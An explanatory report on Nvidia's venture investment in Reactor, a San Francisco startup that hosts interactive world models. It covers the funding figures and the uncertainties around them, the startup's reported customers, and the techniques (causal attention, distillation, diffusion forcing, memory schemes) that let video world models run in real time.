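# Nvidia's investment in Reactor, a company that runs world models

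## What is a world model, and where does Reactor fit in?

On October 5, 2026, Reactor, a startup in San Francisco, announced that Nvidia's venture capital arm had invested in it. Reactor sells software and cloud computing for running world models, which are AI models that predict how a scene will change, usually by generating video of it. Shao (2026) reported in *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models* that the company has now raised a total of $74 million.

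For example, a world model might be given the latest image from a camera looking down at a robot arm next to a cup on a table, along with a command for the arm, such as "move five centimetres to the left". The model produces the image that the camera would show a moment later. In that image, the arm is further left, and if it touched the cup, the cup has moved too. The generated image then goes back into the model with the next command, and the model produces another image. After a few hundred rounds, the images form a video of an arm pushing a cup around a table, although no real arm or cup has moved.

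Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, built almost exactly this. They recorded a two-armed robot at tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block, grasping a mug and routing a rope, and stored each recording as a series of camera images paired with the robot's actions. In outline, their model is a function *f* with

next image = *f*(last *N* images, last *N* actions)

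and training adjusts *f* until its predicted image comes as close as possible to the one the camera really took. Nobody programs in what a mug is or how a rope bends, so whatever the model captures of these things has to come from the recordings. When the model runs, each prediction joins the history and the oldest image eventually drops out, which keeps the work per image constant. Wang and colleagues got 15 images a second out of it, for more than ten minutes at a stretch, on a single consumer graphics card. Nvidia's researchers, in *Cosmos 3* (2026), call the same task "forward dynamics": predicting what the camera will see from what it has seen and from the actions.

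The commands don't have to be for a robot. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists models that respond to a keyboard and mouse, to speech, or to a user walking through a place generated from a line of text. It also separates video models by when they take commands. Some take none, and others take a complete list before they start. Interactive models, the kind Reactor wants to run, accept new commands while the video is running, so each command can change everything after it.

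### One name for several things

Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* traces the idea of a world model to a 1943 book by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that organisms carry a small model of the world in their heads and try out actions on it before taking them. AI researchers later used the term in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. There, a world model is a learned prediction of how a situation will change and what reward will follow, which the program can use to plan.

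Since then the term has spread. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found no universally accepted definition, and found the term applied to video generators, language models and even simulators for medicine and climate science. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, divides the field by function into renderers, simulators and planners. For understanding Reactor, it is simpler to group models by their output, which may be video, a 3D scene or a set of numbers.

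Interactive video models, such as Wang and colleagues' simulator and Google's Genie 3, generate frames one after another. Most keep no separate map of the place they show. If the view turns away from a chair and back again, the chair is still there only if the model has carried it over from earlier frames.

Some world models output 3D shapes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) can build an explicit 3D version of a real place from a handful of photographs. Ordinary graphics software can then draw that scene from any angle without running the model again, so hosting this kind of model is very different from hosting one that generates video. Atlas can also generate up to a minute of video at a time, so a single model can produce both kinds of output.

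Then there are models that predict in a compressed internal form and never draw a picture. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best-known example. A robot can plan with a model of this kind as follows:

- An encoder turns the current camera image, and an image of the goal, into lists of numbers.
- The model predicts how the first list would change under each of several candidate sequences of actions.
- The planner picks the sequence whose predicted result lies closest to the goal.
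- The robot carries out the beginning of that sequence, takes a new image, and the process starts again.

This spends no effort on the texture of the tablecloth. The drawback, as Wu and colleagues point out, is that closeness between lists of numbers can miss details the task depends on, and a person cannot easily inspect a forecast that has no picture. (Video models often compute in a compressed form too, because it is faster. Wang and colleagues' simulator does. But it turns every prediction back into an image.)

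Reactor deals in interactive video. Its lead investor, Lightspeed, writes in *The Developer Platform for World Models* (2026) that the company aims to become the standard "inference platform for real-time video models". However, some of the best-known results on world models and robots come from models that generate no video. AWS's *World Models and the multimodal AI stack*, an essay by a venture investor and a member of Amazon's cloud business, cites one such model, V-JEPA 2, which had an 80 percent success rate at picking up and placing objects in unfamiliar laboratories after training on only 62 hours of robot video. This striking result supports learned prediction in general, but it is weak evidence of demand for a service that streams generated video.

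### Clips, chatbots and physics simulators

The closest relative of an interactive world model is a text-to-video model such as OpenAI's Sora, now discontinued, which turned a written prompt into a finished clip. Whether Sora was itself a world model is disputed. OpenAI's launch led many people to call it a "world simulator", but researchers from Peking University, the video company Kuaishou and elsewhere excluded such models from their definition because the viewer can't affect the result, according to The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model*. A clip generator can spend several minutes working on all its frames together, but an interactive model can't finish the next frames until it receives the user's latest input, and by then the user is already waiting.

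A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, and a world model can predict the next images from earlier ones with much the same kind of neural network. According to World Labs, language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn the statistical structure of space and time. People also use the output differently. Someone reading a chatbot's answer will hardly notice a quarter-second delay, but someone steering through a generated street will notice it.

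A physics simulator calculates behaviour from rules, whereas a world model learns it from recordings. For the simulator, engineers build the cup as a 3D object, give it a weight and a friction coefficient, and write the rules for how objects collide. This takes a lot of work, and Alberto Taiuti, Reactor's co-founder and chief executive, told Shao that world models could remove some of it by generating environments from prompts. Nvidia's DreamDojo, a world model for robotics, turns a robot's motor commands directly into video, with no 3D objects or hand-written rules of motion, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*. Wang and colleagues argue that their model is closer to reality than conventional simulators because it learned from recordings of a real robot.

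The developer gives up the guarantee that objects will stay consistent. A physics simulator keeps a record of where a cup is, even when the camera cannot see it. In a generated video, the cup can disappear behind a box and come out a different colour. Wu and colleagues distinguish temporal coherence, which means that neighbouring frames fit together, from world consistency, which means that some possible course of events could have produced the whole video. Neither property implies the other. In their example, an ice cube melts while hidden from view. A model that simply reproduces the cube as it last appeared will show it whole again, which is inconsistent even though every frame looks fine.

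How much this error matters depends on the customer. A film director who gets a wrong cup can ask for another take, but a robotics engineer may not notice the error and may draw the wrong conclusion about the robot.

### Some working vocabulary

Reactor's business is inference, which means running a trained model to get outputs from it. A developer trains a model once or a few times, and every use after that is inference.

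A policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's observations into actions. A world model is also a neural network that takes in camera images, but it predicts the results of the robot's actions. A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting situation, either on a real robot or in a simulated world. In a generated world, the policy receives an image and outputs an action, then the world model produces the next image, and this repeats until the robot has done the job or run out of time.

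Frame rate is the number of images shown per second. Latency is the delay between two events, so a latency figure means little unless both events are specified. For an interactive model, the useful measure is usually the time between a user or policy sending a command and the first image reflecting it appearing. A high frame rate does not guarantee a short delay, though people often assume it does. A television broadcast can run at fifty frames a second and still reach viewers several seconds after the events it shows.

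Another reason to distinguish frame rate from delay is that many world models produce frames in small groups. The video encoder in *Cosmos 3* packs four frames into each prediction step, so 24 frames a second takes only six steps. If an interactive model worked the same way and took one new command per step, a command could wait up to a sixth of a second before the model began to act on it, and the frame rate would not reflect this delay. Wu and colleagues therefore call frames per second "ambiguous" as a measure of real-time performance. They ask developers to report the delay from control to display, how much it varies, and the hardware used.

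### Who supplies whom

Between a chip factory and somebody using a generated world there are usually five kinds of business:

- The chipmaker designs the processors. Nvidia is the one that matters most here.
- The cloud provider fills data centres with those chips and rents them out, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) does.
- The hosting platform runs other people's models on its own or rented chips and sells access to them. This is Reactor's place.
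- The model developer trains the world model. Overworld, which makes interactive world models, is using Reactor's platform.
- The application builder turns the model into something people use, such as a game, a film tool or a test environment for robots.

At its launch in May, Reactor (2026) called itself the "critical layer between the model labs and the developers". These developers, who build applications, access models through Reactor's programming tools and pay by usage, at rates Reactor sets for each type of model.

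Companies can fill more than one role on this list. Nvidia also develops its own world models, including Cosmos and DreamDojo. Rival chipmaker AMD said in late September that it would buy World Labs, a model developer, for $8.2 billion in stock. Cloud providers and model developers could also offer hosting, so an independent host has to give customers a reason to choose it over them.

Reactor's customers so far come largely from entertainment. The company told Shao that Hollywood studios, advertising platforms and streaming services have active projects on its platform, but it sees robots as a major area of focus. In robotics the user of the generated video is often a program instead of a person, and there are three main things the program, or its developer, might want from it:

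- Testing a policy: running it in a generated world to see how well it does a task.
- Training a policy: using generated experience to improve it.
- Controlling a robot: running the world model while a real robot works, so that its predictions help to choose the robot's next actions.

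## What was disclosed about the investment?

Alberto Taiuti and Bryce Schmidtchen founded Reactor in 2025. According to Lightspeed, they had met at Apple on the early team for the Vision Pro headset, where they worked on video models and the systems for running them. A headset has to redraw its picture whenever the wearer's head moves, and any lag can make people feel sick, so the job was good preparation for a company that sells fast video. Taiuti later co-founded Luma AI, which generates images and video, and was its chief technology officer. Schmidtchen, now Reactor's chief technology officer, specialised in computer vision and in kernel optimisation, which means rewriting the small programs that run on a graphics chip to make them faster.

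Taiuti told Shao that the company began with the question of how to run a world model once someone has trained it. Taiuti had faced a version of the same question for finished clips when building Luma's infrastructure.

### From the seed round to the launch

Startups usually raise a seed round to pay for a first product, then a Series A to turn it into a business. Lightspeed, a venture capital firm, co-led Reactor's seed round, which its short profile of the company, *Reactor*, dates to 2025. The round probably closed around November, since Lightspeed wrote on May 28, 2026 that six months had passed since the investment.

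In May 2026, Reactor showed an early preview of its platform, which Inshorts covered in *AI firm Reactor unveils early preview of real-time world models*. Reactor then launched publicly on May 28 and announced $59 million in funding. The total combines the seed round and Series A, and neither Reactor nor Lightspeed gave the size of each.

Lightspeed led the Series A. In its press release, Reactor (2026) also listed WndrCo, Amplify Partners, Sky9 Capital, FPV Ventures, Abstract Ventures and unnamed "additional investors" as backers. Jeffrey Katzenberg, a founding partner of WndrCo and former head of DreamWorks Animation, agreed to become a board observer, a role that normally means attending meetings without a vote. AWS became the company's preferred cloud provider. Reactor described it as a strategic partner and did not list it among the investors.

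In July, a small team backed by Reactor released OpenDreamer, a reproduction of Google DeepMind's world model Dreamer 4. According to Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026), the release includes the complete training code, a written account of what went wrong, and a browser demo that lets viewers switch, frame by frame, between real Minecraft footage and the model's imitation of it. People can also explore the model through Reactor's service, according to AI Engineer's company profile *Reactor*.

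Giving this away makes sense for a startup that hosts models. Lightspeed noted in May that Genie 3 and other leading interactive models were still research demonstrations that outside developers couldn't call from their own programs. Reactor can sell access only to models it can get, so it gains from every good model that anyone may run.

### How much of the money came from Nvidia?

On October 5, Reactor announced that Nvidia's venture capital arm, NVentures, and the independent venture firm Sapphire Ventures had joined its previously announced Series A. Shao gave the new total as $74 million. Nexithon Technologies' *A World Model Answers in 40 Milliseconds. The Average Stack Takes 400* (2026), an article on a technology and investment site, reports that the company's release did not include a total.

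The difference between the two totals is

$74 million − $59 million = $15 million

or between $14 million and $16 million, if both are rounded to the nearest million. Provided that both totals count the same things, this is what Reactor raised between the two announcements. It includes Nvidia's money and Sapphire's, and possibly more from the earlier investors as well. Nvidia could have put in $1 million or $14 million, and no public evidence favours either. An even split with Sapphire would come to $7.5 million each, but that would be a guess.

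Nexithon Technologies was inconsistent about whether the $74 million Reactor has raised includes Nvidia's investment. At the start of its article, it wrote that the investment came on top of $74 million that Reactor had already raised, which would leave the amount raised in October unknown. Further down, it treated $74 million as the total including October, up 25 percent from May. Shao, who interviewed Taiuti, wrote that the new investors brought the total to $74 million, so the figure very probably includes the October money.

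Even the whole $15 million would be a small sum for Nvidia. AMD agreed to pay more than 500 times as much for World Labs, although AMD is buying that company outright. An investment this small could be part of a serious plan for world models or a cheap way to monitor their development.

Several other terms would help to tell these apart, but the companies have not disclosed them:

- The valuation, which is the price the investors put on the whole company. Without it, nobody outside can work out what share Nvidia owns. For example, $5 million buys 5 percent of a company worth $100 million after the investment, but only 1 percent of one worth $500 million.
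- The type of investment and the rights that came with it. Nvidia may have bought shares, or something that converts into shares later. Investors sometimes also negotiate a board seat, or a right to take part in future rounds.
- Any commitment to buy chips. Nexithon Technologies found nothing in the announcement to say that Nvidia had won Reactor's computing business. Reactor already runs models on Nvidia's chips, and on Amazon's, so it could go on using Nvidia's without having promised anything.
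- Help other than money. Nvidia offers the companies that NVentures backs access to its technical teams, integration with its software and help with reaching customers. For a young hosting platform this might be worth more than the cash, but neither company has said how much of it Reactor will get.

### When did Nvidia invest?

Shao reported in October that NVentures was a new investor. But Nexithon Technologies wrote that Reactor had already listed NVentures as an investor in its May launch post, which would mean that Nvidia invested at least four months before the announcement.

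Reactor's press release of May 28 doesn't support this. It names six investors, and NVentures is not one of them. Lightspeed's post from the same day doesn't mention Nvidia as an investor either. But the press release also mentions unnamed "additional investors", who could have included NVentures, so it doesn't rule out an earlier date.

The conflict could have a few explanations. NVentures might have invested by May and delayed the publicity until October. Reactor might have added NVentures to the investor list in an old post after the October deal, so that later readers would think Nvidia had been an investor from the start. Or Nexithon Technologies might have made a mistake, as it did with the $74 million. An edited post would fit both accounts, but there is no direct evidence that Reactor edited it.

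Anders Ranum, a partner at Sapphire, wrote on the morning of the October announcement that the firm was backing Reactor "alongside NVIDIA", as quoted by Nexithon Technologies. This confirms that both firms are investors, but it is consistent with Nvidia having invested either in October or earlier. October is the better-supported date for Nvidia's investment, though only the date of the announcement is certain.

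If NVentures had invested by May, the $59 million would include some of its money, and Nvidia's total investment could be more than $15 million.

It also matters for Nexithon Technologies' account of the deal, in which Nvidia invested ten days after Schmidtchen spoke publicly about running Reactor's models on Amazon's rival chip. If Nvidia was already an investor in May, its investment didn't follow those remarks. Even if it wasn't, venture investors usually negotiate for weeks before a deal becomes public, so a ten-day gap is poor evidence that the two events were connected.

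### What is the money for?

Taiuti told Shao that Reactor would use the investment to secure more computing capacity, expand its team and buy robot hardware for testing its systems.

One would expect a hosting platform to spend money on computing capacity. Reactor has reserved hundreds of high-end Nvidia chips through AWS and Nebius, another cloud provider, according to Nexithon Technologies, and it has deployments running or planned in the United States, Europe, Japan and Korea. It needs chips in several regions because distance adds to the delay between a user's command and the resulting picture.

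Reactor said in May that its staff had come from Apple, Netflix, Meta, Google, Adobe, Microsoft and Replicate, which runs a hosting platform for AI models. It advertised experience in graphics, real-time systems, interactive media and large-scale AI infrastructure, but did not mention robotics.

This makes the robot hardware the most interesting of the three purchases. Taiuti argues for moving into robotics because the models and computing work are similar to those in interactive media, so the same core software can run both. That is plausible for the computing, but errors in the generated video matter more in robotics than in film. Reactor can learn about these errors by connecting real robots to its service and comparing what happens with what the model generated. The plan to buy robots suggests that much of this testing was still to come in October, although the company may have worked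 with other people's robots before then.

Some performance figures may arrive soon. Nexithon Technologies reported that Reactor had promised to publish results on named Nvidia hardware by December 31, 2026.

### Who is using Reactor?

Reactor and its investors have described its customers in several ways that are easy to read too much into. "Live in production" means that a service is running for real users, but its developer may not be paying for it. An "active project" could be a large contract or two engineers trying out a free account, and "demand" may mean only that people have asked about the service.

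| Who | What they are reported to be doing | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Overworld | Paying for production use, as the first customer to do so | Sapphire, via Nexithon Technologies |
| Visko and Moonlake | Live in production; payment not stated | Sapphire, via Nexithon Technologies |
| Unnamed Hollywood studios, advertising platforms and streaming services | Running active projects | The company, via Shao |
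| Unnamed robotics companies | Showing "active customer demand" | Reactor, in May |

Overworld is the strongest case. In May, Reactor said only that Overworld was using its platform to help develop interactive world models, and Overworld's chief executive, Louis Castricato, endorsed Reactor in the same press release. By October, Sapphire was calling Overworld a paying customer. This suggests progress, though Sapphire has a financial interest in making Reactor look successful, and nobody has said how much Overworld pays.

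A little outside evidence suggests that developers with no connection to Visko can build on its model through Reactor. TanStack, which makes open-source tools for web developers, has published example code that generates a world through Reactor using a model called "visko-orbis-stable". The developer's server sends a written prompt to Reactor and gets back a token, a temporary pass that the user's browser uses to connect and play the generated video. The example doesn't show how many developers do this or whether Visko earns anything from it.

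Overworld develops models rather than applications, and Visko appears to do the same. A model developer may pay Reactor to run its model, or it may supply the model and let Reactor charge application builders for each use. Reactor hasn't published how it splits usage fees with model developers. A long list of models on the platform is therefore a sign of supply, and the list could grow quickly while revenue stayed small.

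The public evidence is weakest for robotics. Reactor named no robotics customer in May, and there is none in Shao's October report, although Taiuti talked at length there about robots. When Lightspeed explained in May why it was investing a second time, it wrote mainly about developers building interactive video, and about media and entertainment. It mentioned "physical simulation" only as one of several markets that might open up later.

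## How does a world model generate video fast enough to respond?

Many interactive world models are adapted from ordinary video generators, which are far too slow to steer. Since late 2024, developers have made them fast enough by changing the order in which they produce frames and reducing the computation each frame needs.

One example is MIRA, an interactive world model that the AI company General Intuition, the research lab Kyutai and the games company Epic Games released in July 2026. It imitates Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football, and lets four people drive at once, each with their own view of the pitch. Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (*MIRA*, 2026) trained it on 10,000 hours of matches between bots. The model has 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and runs on a single B200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

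### From noise to a picture

MIRA is a diffusion model, which means that it makes a picture by removing noise in repeated steps. A session goes like this:

1. An encoder compresses a short clip of real gameplay, which gives the model a starting point.
2. The model fills the next compressed frame with random numbers, or noise.
3. A transformer, the type of neural network also used in chatbots, removes the noise in a few steps. It draws on the earlier compressed frames and on the keys the players are pressing.
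4. A decoder turns the clean compressed frame into two ordinary video frames for each player.
5. The compressed frame joins the history, and the model starts on the next one.

The compression is drastic. A square of 32 by 32 pixels, over two frames and with three colour values per pixel, contains

32 × 32 × 2 × 3 = 6,144 numbers

and MIRA's encoder reduces these to 32, so the transformer has 192 times fewer numbers to work on. This saves time, and it also seems to make the prediction problem easier. Hu and colleagues trained two smaller models that worked directly on pixels, with the same total number of training steps as a compressed version. They compared them by FID, a standard measure of how far generated frames differ statistically from real ones, where lower is better. The compressed version scored 10.7 after four seconds of video, and the pixel versions scored 81.0 and 104.9.

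To train the transformer, the developers take a clean compressed frame and mix it with noise:

noisy frame = *t* × clean frame + (1 − *t*) × noise

Here *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean frame). The network receives the noisy frame and has to predict the clean frame minus the noise. This difference is the direction the numbers need to move. When the model generates video, there is no clean frame, so it starts from pure noise, moves a little way in the predicted direction, and predicts again from there.

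The network normally can't turn noise into a frame in one step, because the same noise could become many different frames. If a car might swerve left or right, the first prediction points towards a blurry average of the two. The prediction becomes more specific as the picture forms, so the network has to keep updating it. Ordinary video models often take about 50 of these denoising steps.

### Why can't an ordinary video model be steered midway?

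An ordinary video model removes the noise from all the frames of a clip together. Its transformer uses attention, comparing each part of the video with the other parts and drawing information from the relevant ones. These comparisons run both ways in time, so if a character jumps, the model can adjust the take-off to fit the landing and vice versa.

A bidirectional video diffusion model generates all the frames of a clip together, comparing each with every other. This helps quality, but no frame is ready until all of them are. *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a wait of 219 seconds for a 128-frame clip. Longer clips are disproportionately slow, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of frames.

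A faster chip would shorten the wait but wouldn't let the user steer the clip. The early frames depend on the later ones, so the model needs the commands for the whole clip before it can begin. If the user changes their mind at frame 60, frames 1 to 59 already depend on later frames that no longer match what the user wants.

Robot world models have the same problem. *WorldLine* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates a whole video from a complete list of the robot's movements. To let a user or policy change course during the video, the researchers had to train a second version, which accepts new commands every 16 frames.

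### Turning a clip generator into a live one

Yin and colleagues, at MIT and Adobe, published one of the first convincing conversions in December 2024. Their model, CausVid, began as an ordinary video generator. They restricted its attention so that each frame could draw only on earlier frames. In mathematical terms, the probability of a whole video becomes a product of smaller predictions:

*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

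where *x*₁ is the first frame and the bar means "given". The model can finish frame 1, show it, and wait for a command before starting on frame 2.

CausVid generates video in chunks, short blocks of consecutive frames, rather than one frame at a time. Within a chunk, each frame can still attend to later frames as well as earlier ones, which keeps motion smooth. Generating in chunks adds little delay because CausVid's decoder already needs a block of compressed frames before it can produce any pixels.

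The restriction also lets the model reuse earlier work. For attention, a transformer computes two lists of numbers for each part of each frame. The key helps other parts judge whether this one is relevant to them, and the value is the information they take from it if it is. Once a frame is finished and nothing later can affect it, its keys and values never change. The model can store them in a key-value cache and look them up for every later frame. An ordinary video model has nothing final to store, as all its frames keep changing until the last denoising step. (The cache has to stay in the chip's memory for as long as the session lasts, which is one reason live sessions are awkward to host.)

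Even with the cache, 50 denoising steps per chunk would be far too slow. Yin and colleagues cut them to four by distillation, in which a fast "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a slow "teacher". The student generates a video, the developers add noise to it, and two networks estimate how to remove the noise: the original teacher and a network trained only on the student's videos. The difference between their estimates shows how the student's videos typically depart from the teacher's, and training reduces that departure without requiring the student to match individual videos. The teacher can keep its two-way attention, so the student, which works only from the past, learns from a model that takes the whole clip into account.

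CausVid showed its first frames after 1.3 seconds and then produced 9.4 frames a second on a single chip.

MIRA uses another kind of distillation. The network learns to take one large denoising step that gives the same result as two steps half its size. Because it learns this at every step size, one or two steps can replace many. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the version trained this way beat the standard one at every number of steps, and its advantage was largest when there were only a few.

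### Getting the model to obey

CausVid takes written prompts, which the user can change during the video. For a game or a robot, the model also needs to respond to each key press or movement at the right moment.

MIRA converts the key presses of all four players into a list of numbers that rescale the values inside every block of the transformer. The model has to learn from the recordings which key moves which car. Hu and colleagues found that the pictures became realistic early in training, while the model's response to commands kept improving long afterwards. A realistic demo is therefore weak evidence that a model follows its controls.

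Commands that were rare in the training data work worst. The model also produces actions the player didn't command. In about forty minutes of human play, Hu and colleagues counted roughly 80 speed boosts and 30 jumps without the corresponding key press. They trace the clearest cases to the bots' habits. The bots begin almost every match by boosting towards the ball, so the model tends to produce a boost at kick-off even when the player doesn't press the key.

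For robots, the form of the commands given to the model makes a large difference. Zheng, Li and colleagues use the robot's geometry to calculate where its gripper should appear in the camera image, and give the model a map with that spot marked. When they gave it the raw control numbers instead, the overlap between the robot's outline in the generated video and in the real one fell from 0.56 to 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is probably because the raw numbers mean different things on different robots and don't indicate where in the picture anything will move.

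### How fast are these models now?

*Causal-rCM* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026), a project involving Tsinghua University and Nvidia, measured how much each change contributes. It ran different versions of Wan 2.1, an open video model with 1.3 billion parameters, on one H100, an older Nvidia chip than the B200. Each compressed frame decodes to four ordinary frames.

| How the model generates | Frames per second | Time to generate the second chunk |
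|---|---|---|
| All frames together, 50 denoising steps | 0.72 | No chunks |
| Chunks of three compressed frames, 4 steps | 17.4 | 0.64 s |
| Chunks of three compressed frames, 1 step | 25.6 | 0.41 s |
| One compressed frame at a time, 4 steps | 8.3 | 0.46 s |
| One compressed frame at a time, 1 step | 15.9 | 0.23 s |

The version with the highest frame rate generates 25.6 frames a second, about 36 times the original model's rate, but it isn't the most responsive. If each version accepted one new command per chunk, a command to this one could wait 0.47 seconds, the length of a chunk of twelve ordinary frames, before the model began to act on it. The version that handles one compressed frame at a time generates only 15.9 frames a second, but could take a new command every 0.25 seconds.

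Cutting the denoising steps from four to one reduces the network's runs per chunk from five to two, because the network runs once more after denoising to put the clean result into the cache. The decoder's work stays the same, so generation becomes less than four times faster.

Surprisingly, the fast versions don't seem to lose quality. The one-step version that generates single compressed frames scored 84.6 on VBench, a common test of video quality, against 82.8 for the slow original, but it would be a mistake to rely too heavily on this result.

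Zheng, He and colleagues found that some of the training methods with the highest VBench scores made water, hair and leaves look too smooth, with little fine detail.

The drawback is clearer in a robot model. When Zheng, Li and colleagues distilled their simulator from 35 denoising steps to four, the time to generate 129 frames fell from 90 seconds to 21. The outline overlap fell from 0.65 to 0.59 on successful recordings from a familiar dataset, and from 0.27 to 0.20 on DROID, a robot dataset they had kept out of training. The faster model therefore lost proportionally more on unfamiliar scenes. It was also still too slow for live use, taking 2.6 seconds to generate each block of 16 frames.

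Other 2026 systems are faster. Wu and colleagues list Vidu S1, which generates voice-controlled characters at up to 42 frames a second on consumer graphics cards, and Wan-Streamer, which reaches 25. Developers also save time by storing numbers with fewer digits and by skipping comparisons with less relevant old frames. These shortcuts are risky in a world model because a small error in processing the user's action can spread through everything that follows.

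### MIRA's time budget

MIRA generates 10 compressed frames a second, so it has

1,000 ms ÷ 10 = 100 ms

for each one. Each compressed frame becomes two video frames, which gives 20 frames a second, or 50 milliseconds per video frame. Hu and colleagues report that the whole process, from the transformer to the decoded picture, takes about 70 milliseconds. This leaves 30 milliseconds to spare, which helps to absorb irregular delays. Because the video frames arrive in pairs, the server holds them in a short queue and sends them out at even intervals.

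Distillation is essential to staying within the time budget. If one run of the transformer took 20 milliseconds, two denoising steps would take 40, leaving time for the decoder, but 50 steps would take a second, ten times the budget.

It is also possible to estimate the delay between a key press and the first frame that reflects it. If the model starts a new compressed frame every 100 milliseconds, a key press that arrives just in time needs only the 70 milliseconds of computing. One that arrives just too late has to wait for the next start:

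100 ms + 70 ms = 170 ms

The delay on the server is therefore between 70 and 170 milliseconds, plus any time in the queue. The player also waits for the signal to travel over the internet to the server and back.

### Why does the picture get worse over time?

Each frame a live model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so a small mistake can grow, a problem researchers call drift. In an example from *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026), a robot handles a bowl in a generated video, and within seconds the bowl dissolves into a shapeless blob, which would ruin any test of whether the robot had picked it up.

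The usual explanation is a mismatch between training and use. In teacher forcing, the simplest training method, the model learns to predict the next frame from real earlier frames. In use, it has to predict from its own slightly faulty frames, which it wasn't trained on.

Diffusion forcing is a remedy that takes little extra compute. The developers add a different amount of noise to each frame during training, so the model learns to generate video from imperfect earlier frames. Hu and colleagues compared diffusion forcing with teacher forcing on smaller versions of MIRA. After four seconds, the FID (lower is better) was 32.5 with teacher forcing and 10.7 with diffusion forcing. Teacher forcing's score then rose to about ten times that of diffusion forcing, which stayed roughly level for the full five minutes of the test.

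CausVid also used diffusion forcing, but *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified a flaw in its approach. During distillation, CausVid's student model generated videos from noisy versions of real frames. In use, it would have only its own frames to generate from, so the training corrected videos unlike the ones the model would produce.

Huang and colleagues made training work the same way as use. The model generates a whole video from its own earlier frames, with the key-value cache running, and the training method then evaluates the complete video. Generating frames one after another during training could require a lot of computation, so they used a model with few denoising steps and calculated corrections for only one of those steps per frame. The model ran at 17 frames a second on one H100, with a delay of less than a second before the first frames.

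Self Forcing reduced drift but didn't end it. According to *Rolling Forcing* (2025), severe errors still build up once such a model goes beyond the length of video it trained on. *Rolling Forcing* permanently keeps the cache of the very first frames, as a reference for how the scene should look, alongside the cache of recent ones. It also works on several upcoming frames at once, leaving more noise in the later ones. Huang and colleagues had already objected to earlier methods of this type because a command can't do much to change frames that are half-made when it arrives. Such a method may therefore suit a long film better than a game.

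*Trajectory Forcing* (2026) points out that colours still shift and pictures still blur in models that train on their own output, so drift must have causes other than the training mismatch. Results from MIRA suggest that compression is one of them. Its encoder is built on DINOv3, an image-recognition network already trained on a huge number of pictures. When Hu and colleagues trained an encoder from scratch instead, it reproduced individual frames more sharply, but the generated video drifted 1.7 times as much over five minutes. They think DINOv3 gives similar scenes similar numbers, so a slightly wrong prediction still decodes to a sensible picture.

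Bardhan and colleagues trained an existing robot world model further with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. They let the model run on its own output until errors built up, then had it generate 16 continuations. They compared each one with the recording of what actually happened and adjusted the model towards the better continuations and away from the worse ones. In video from the external cameras, this cut a standard measure of visible error by 14 percent compared with the best earlier model, and people preferred the new videos 80 percent of the time.

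MIRA's stability is the most impressive result here. Hu and colleagues have seen it run for hours without collapsing. However, Rocket League is an easy case compared with a kitchen, where far more can go wrong. The training matches used three arenas, the same bot drove every car, and there is little randomness once the players' actions are known. FID also measures only whether frames look like Rocket League, so a match could keep a good FID for hours while the model got the match score wrong.

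### What happens to things that leave the view?

MIRA does in fact lose track. The live version keeps the 20 most recent compressed frames, and at 10 a second this is

20 ÷ 10 = 2 seconds

of history. In one example, the match clock should have counted down by five seconds. Instead it read 4:54, 4:53, 4:53, 4:54 and 4:53. After a goal, the game shows a replay, but the replay in MIRA is always of some other goal.

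Hu and colleagues saw the same weakness in a single-player version. If a car stayed out of view for longer than the model's history, it was often gone when the camera turned back. The four-player version largely avoids this because a car that has left one player's view is often still visible in another's. A robot with one camera can't use this solution.

The obvious remedy is a longer history. But every additional frame takes up memory and gives the transformer more to compare, and MIRA has only 30 milliseconds to spare. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to keep old information, and Wu and colleagues describe several:

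- Store old frames along with the camera's position, and fetch the relevant ones when the camera returns. WorldMem does this. The archive keeps growing, and the model can fetch the wrong place if two places look alike.
- Build a 3D map of the scene. This makes it easier to find the right memories, but mistakes in the map persist.
- Keep old frames in a more compressed form than recent ones, as FramePack does. The details that the compression discards are gone for good, unless the system has another copy.
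- Maintain a summary of fixed size and update it as frames drop out of the history. The memory needed stays constant, but each update can lose or distort something.

Most of these help the model show a place as it was, which is enough for a chair but not for the melting ice cube mentioned earlier. A test that only checks whether a room looks the same on a second visit might even give a higher score to a model that keeps the cube whole. LiveWorld, another system in Wu and colleagues' survey, addresses this by keeping a fixed background, continuing to generate the moving things while they are out of sight, and putting them back into the picture when the camera returns.

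## Why is a live session harder to host than a chatbot request?

A chatbot host can send each new message in a conversation to a different machine, because any machine running the same model can process the conversation so far and continue it. A live world-model session is harder to move because its history exists mainly as numbers in one chip's memory, and the next frames are due within a fraction of a second.

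| | Chatbot reply | Video clip on request | Live session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One request, answered a piece of text at a time | One request, with all frames made together | A session of minutes or longer, generated chunk by chunk |
| Deadline | First words soon, then a steady flow | One deadline for the finished clip | A deadline for every chunk |
| What stays in memory | A cache of the conversation, which the host can rebuild | Nothing once the clip is finished | The session state, even while the user pauses |
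| If the machine fails | Another machine reads the text again | Another machine starts the clip again | The picture stops, and the world may be lost |
| If every machine is full | The request waits | The request waits | New users wait, or everyone's video stalls |

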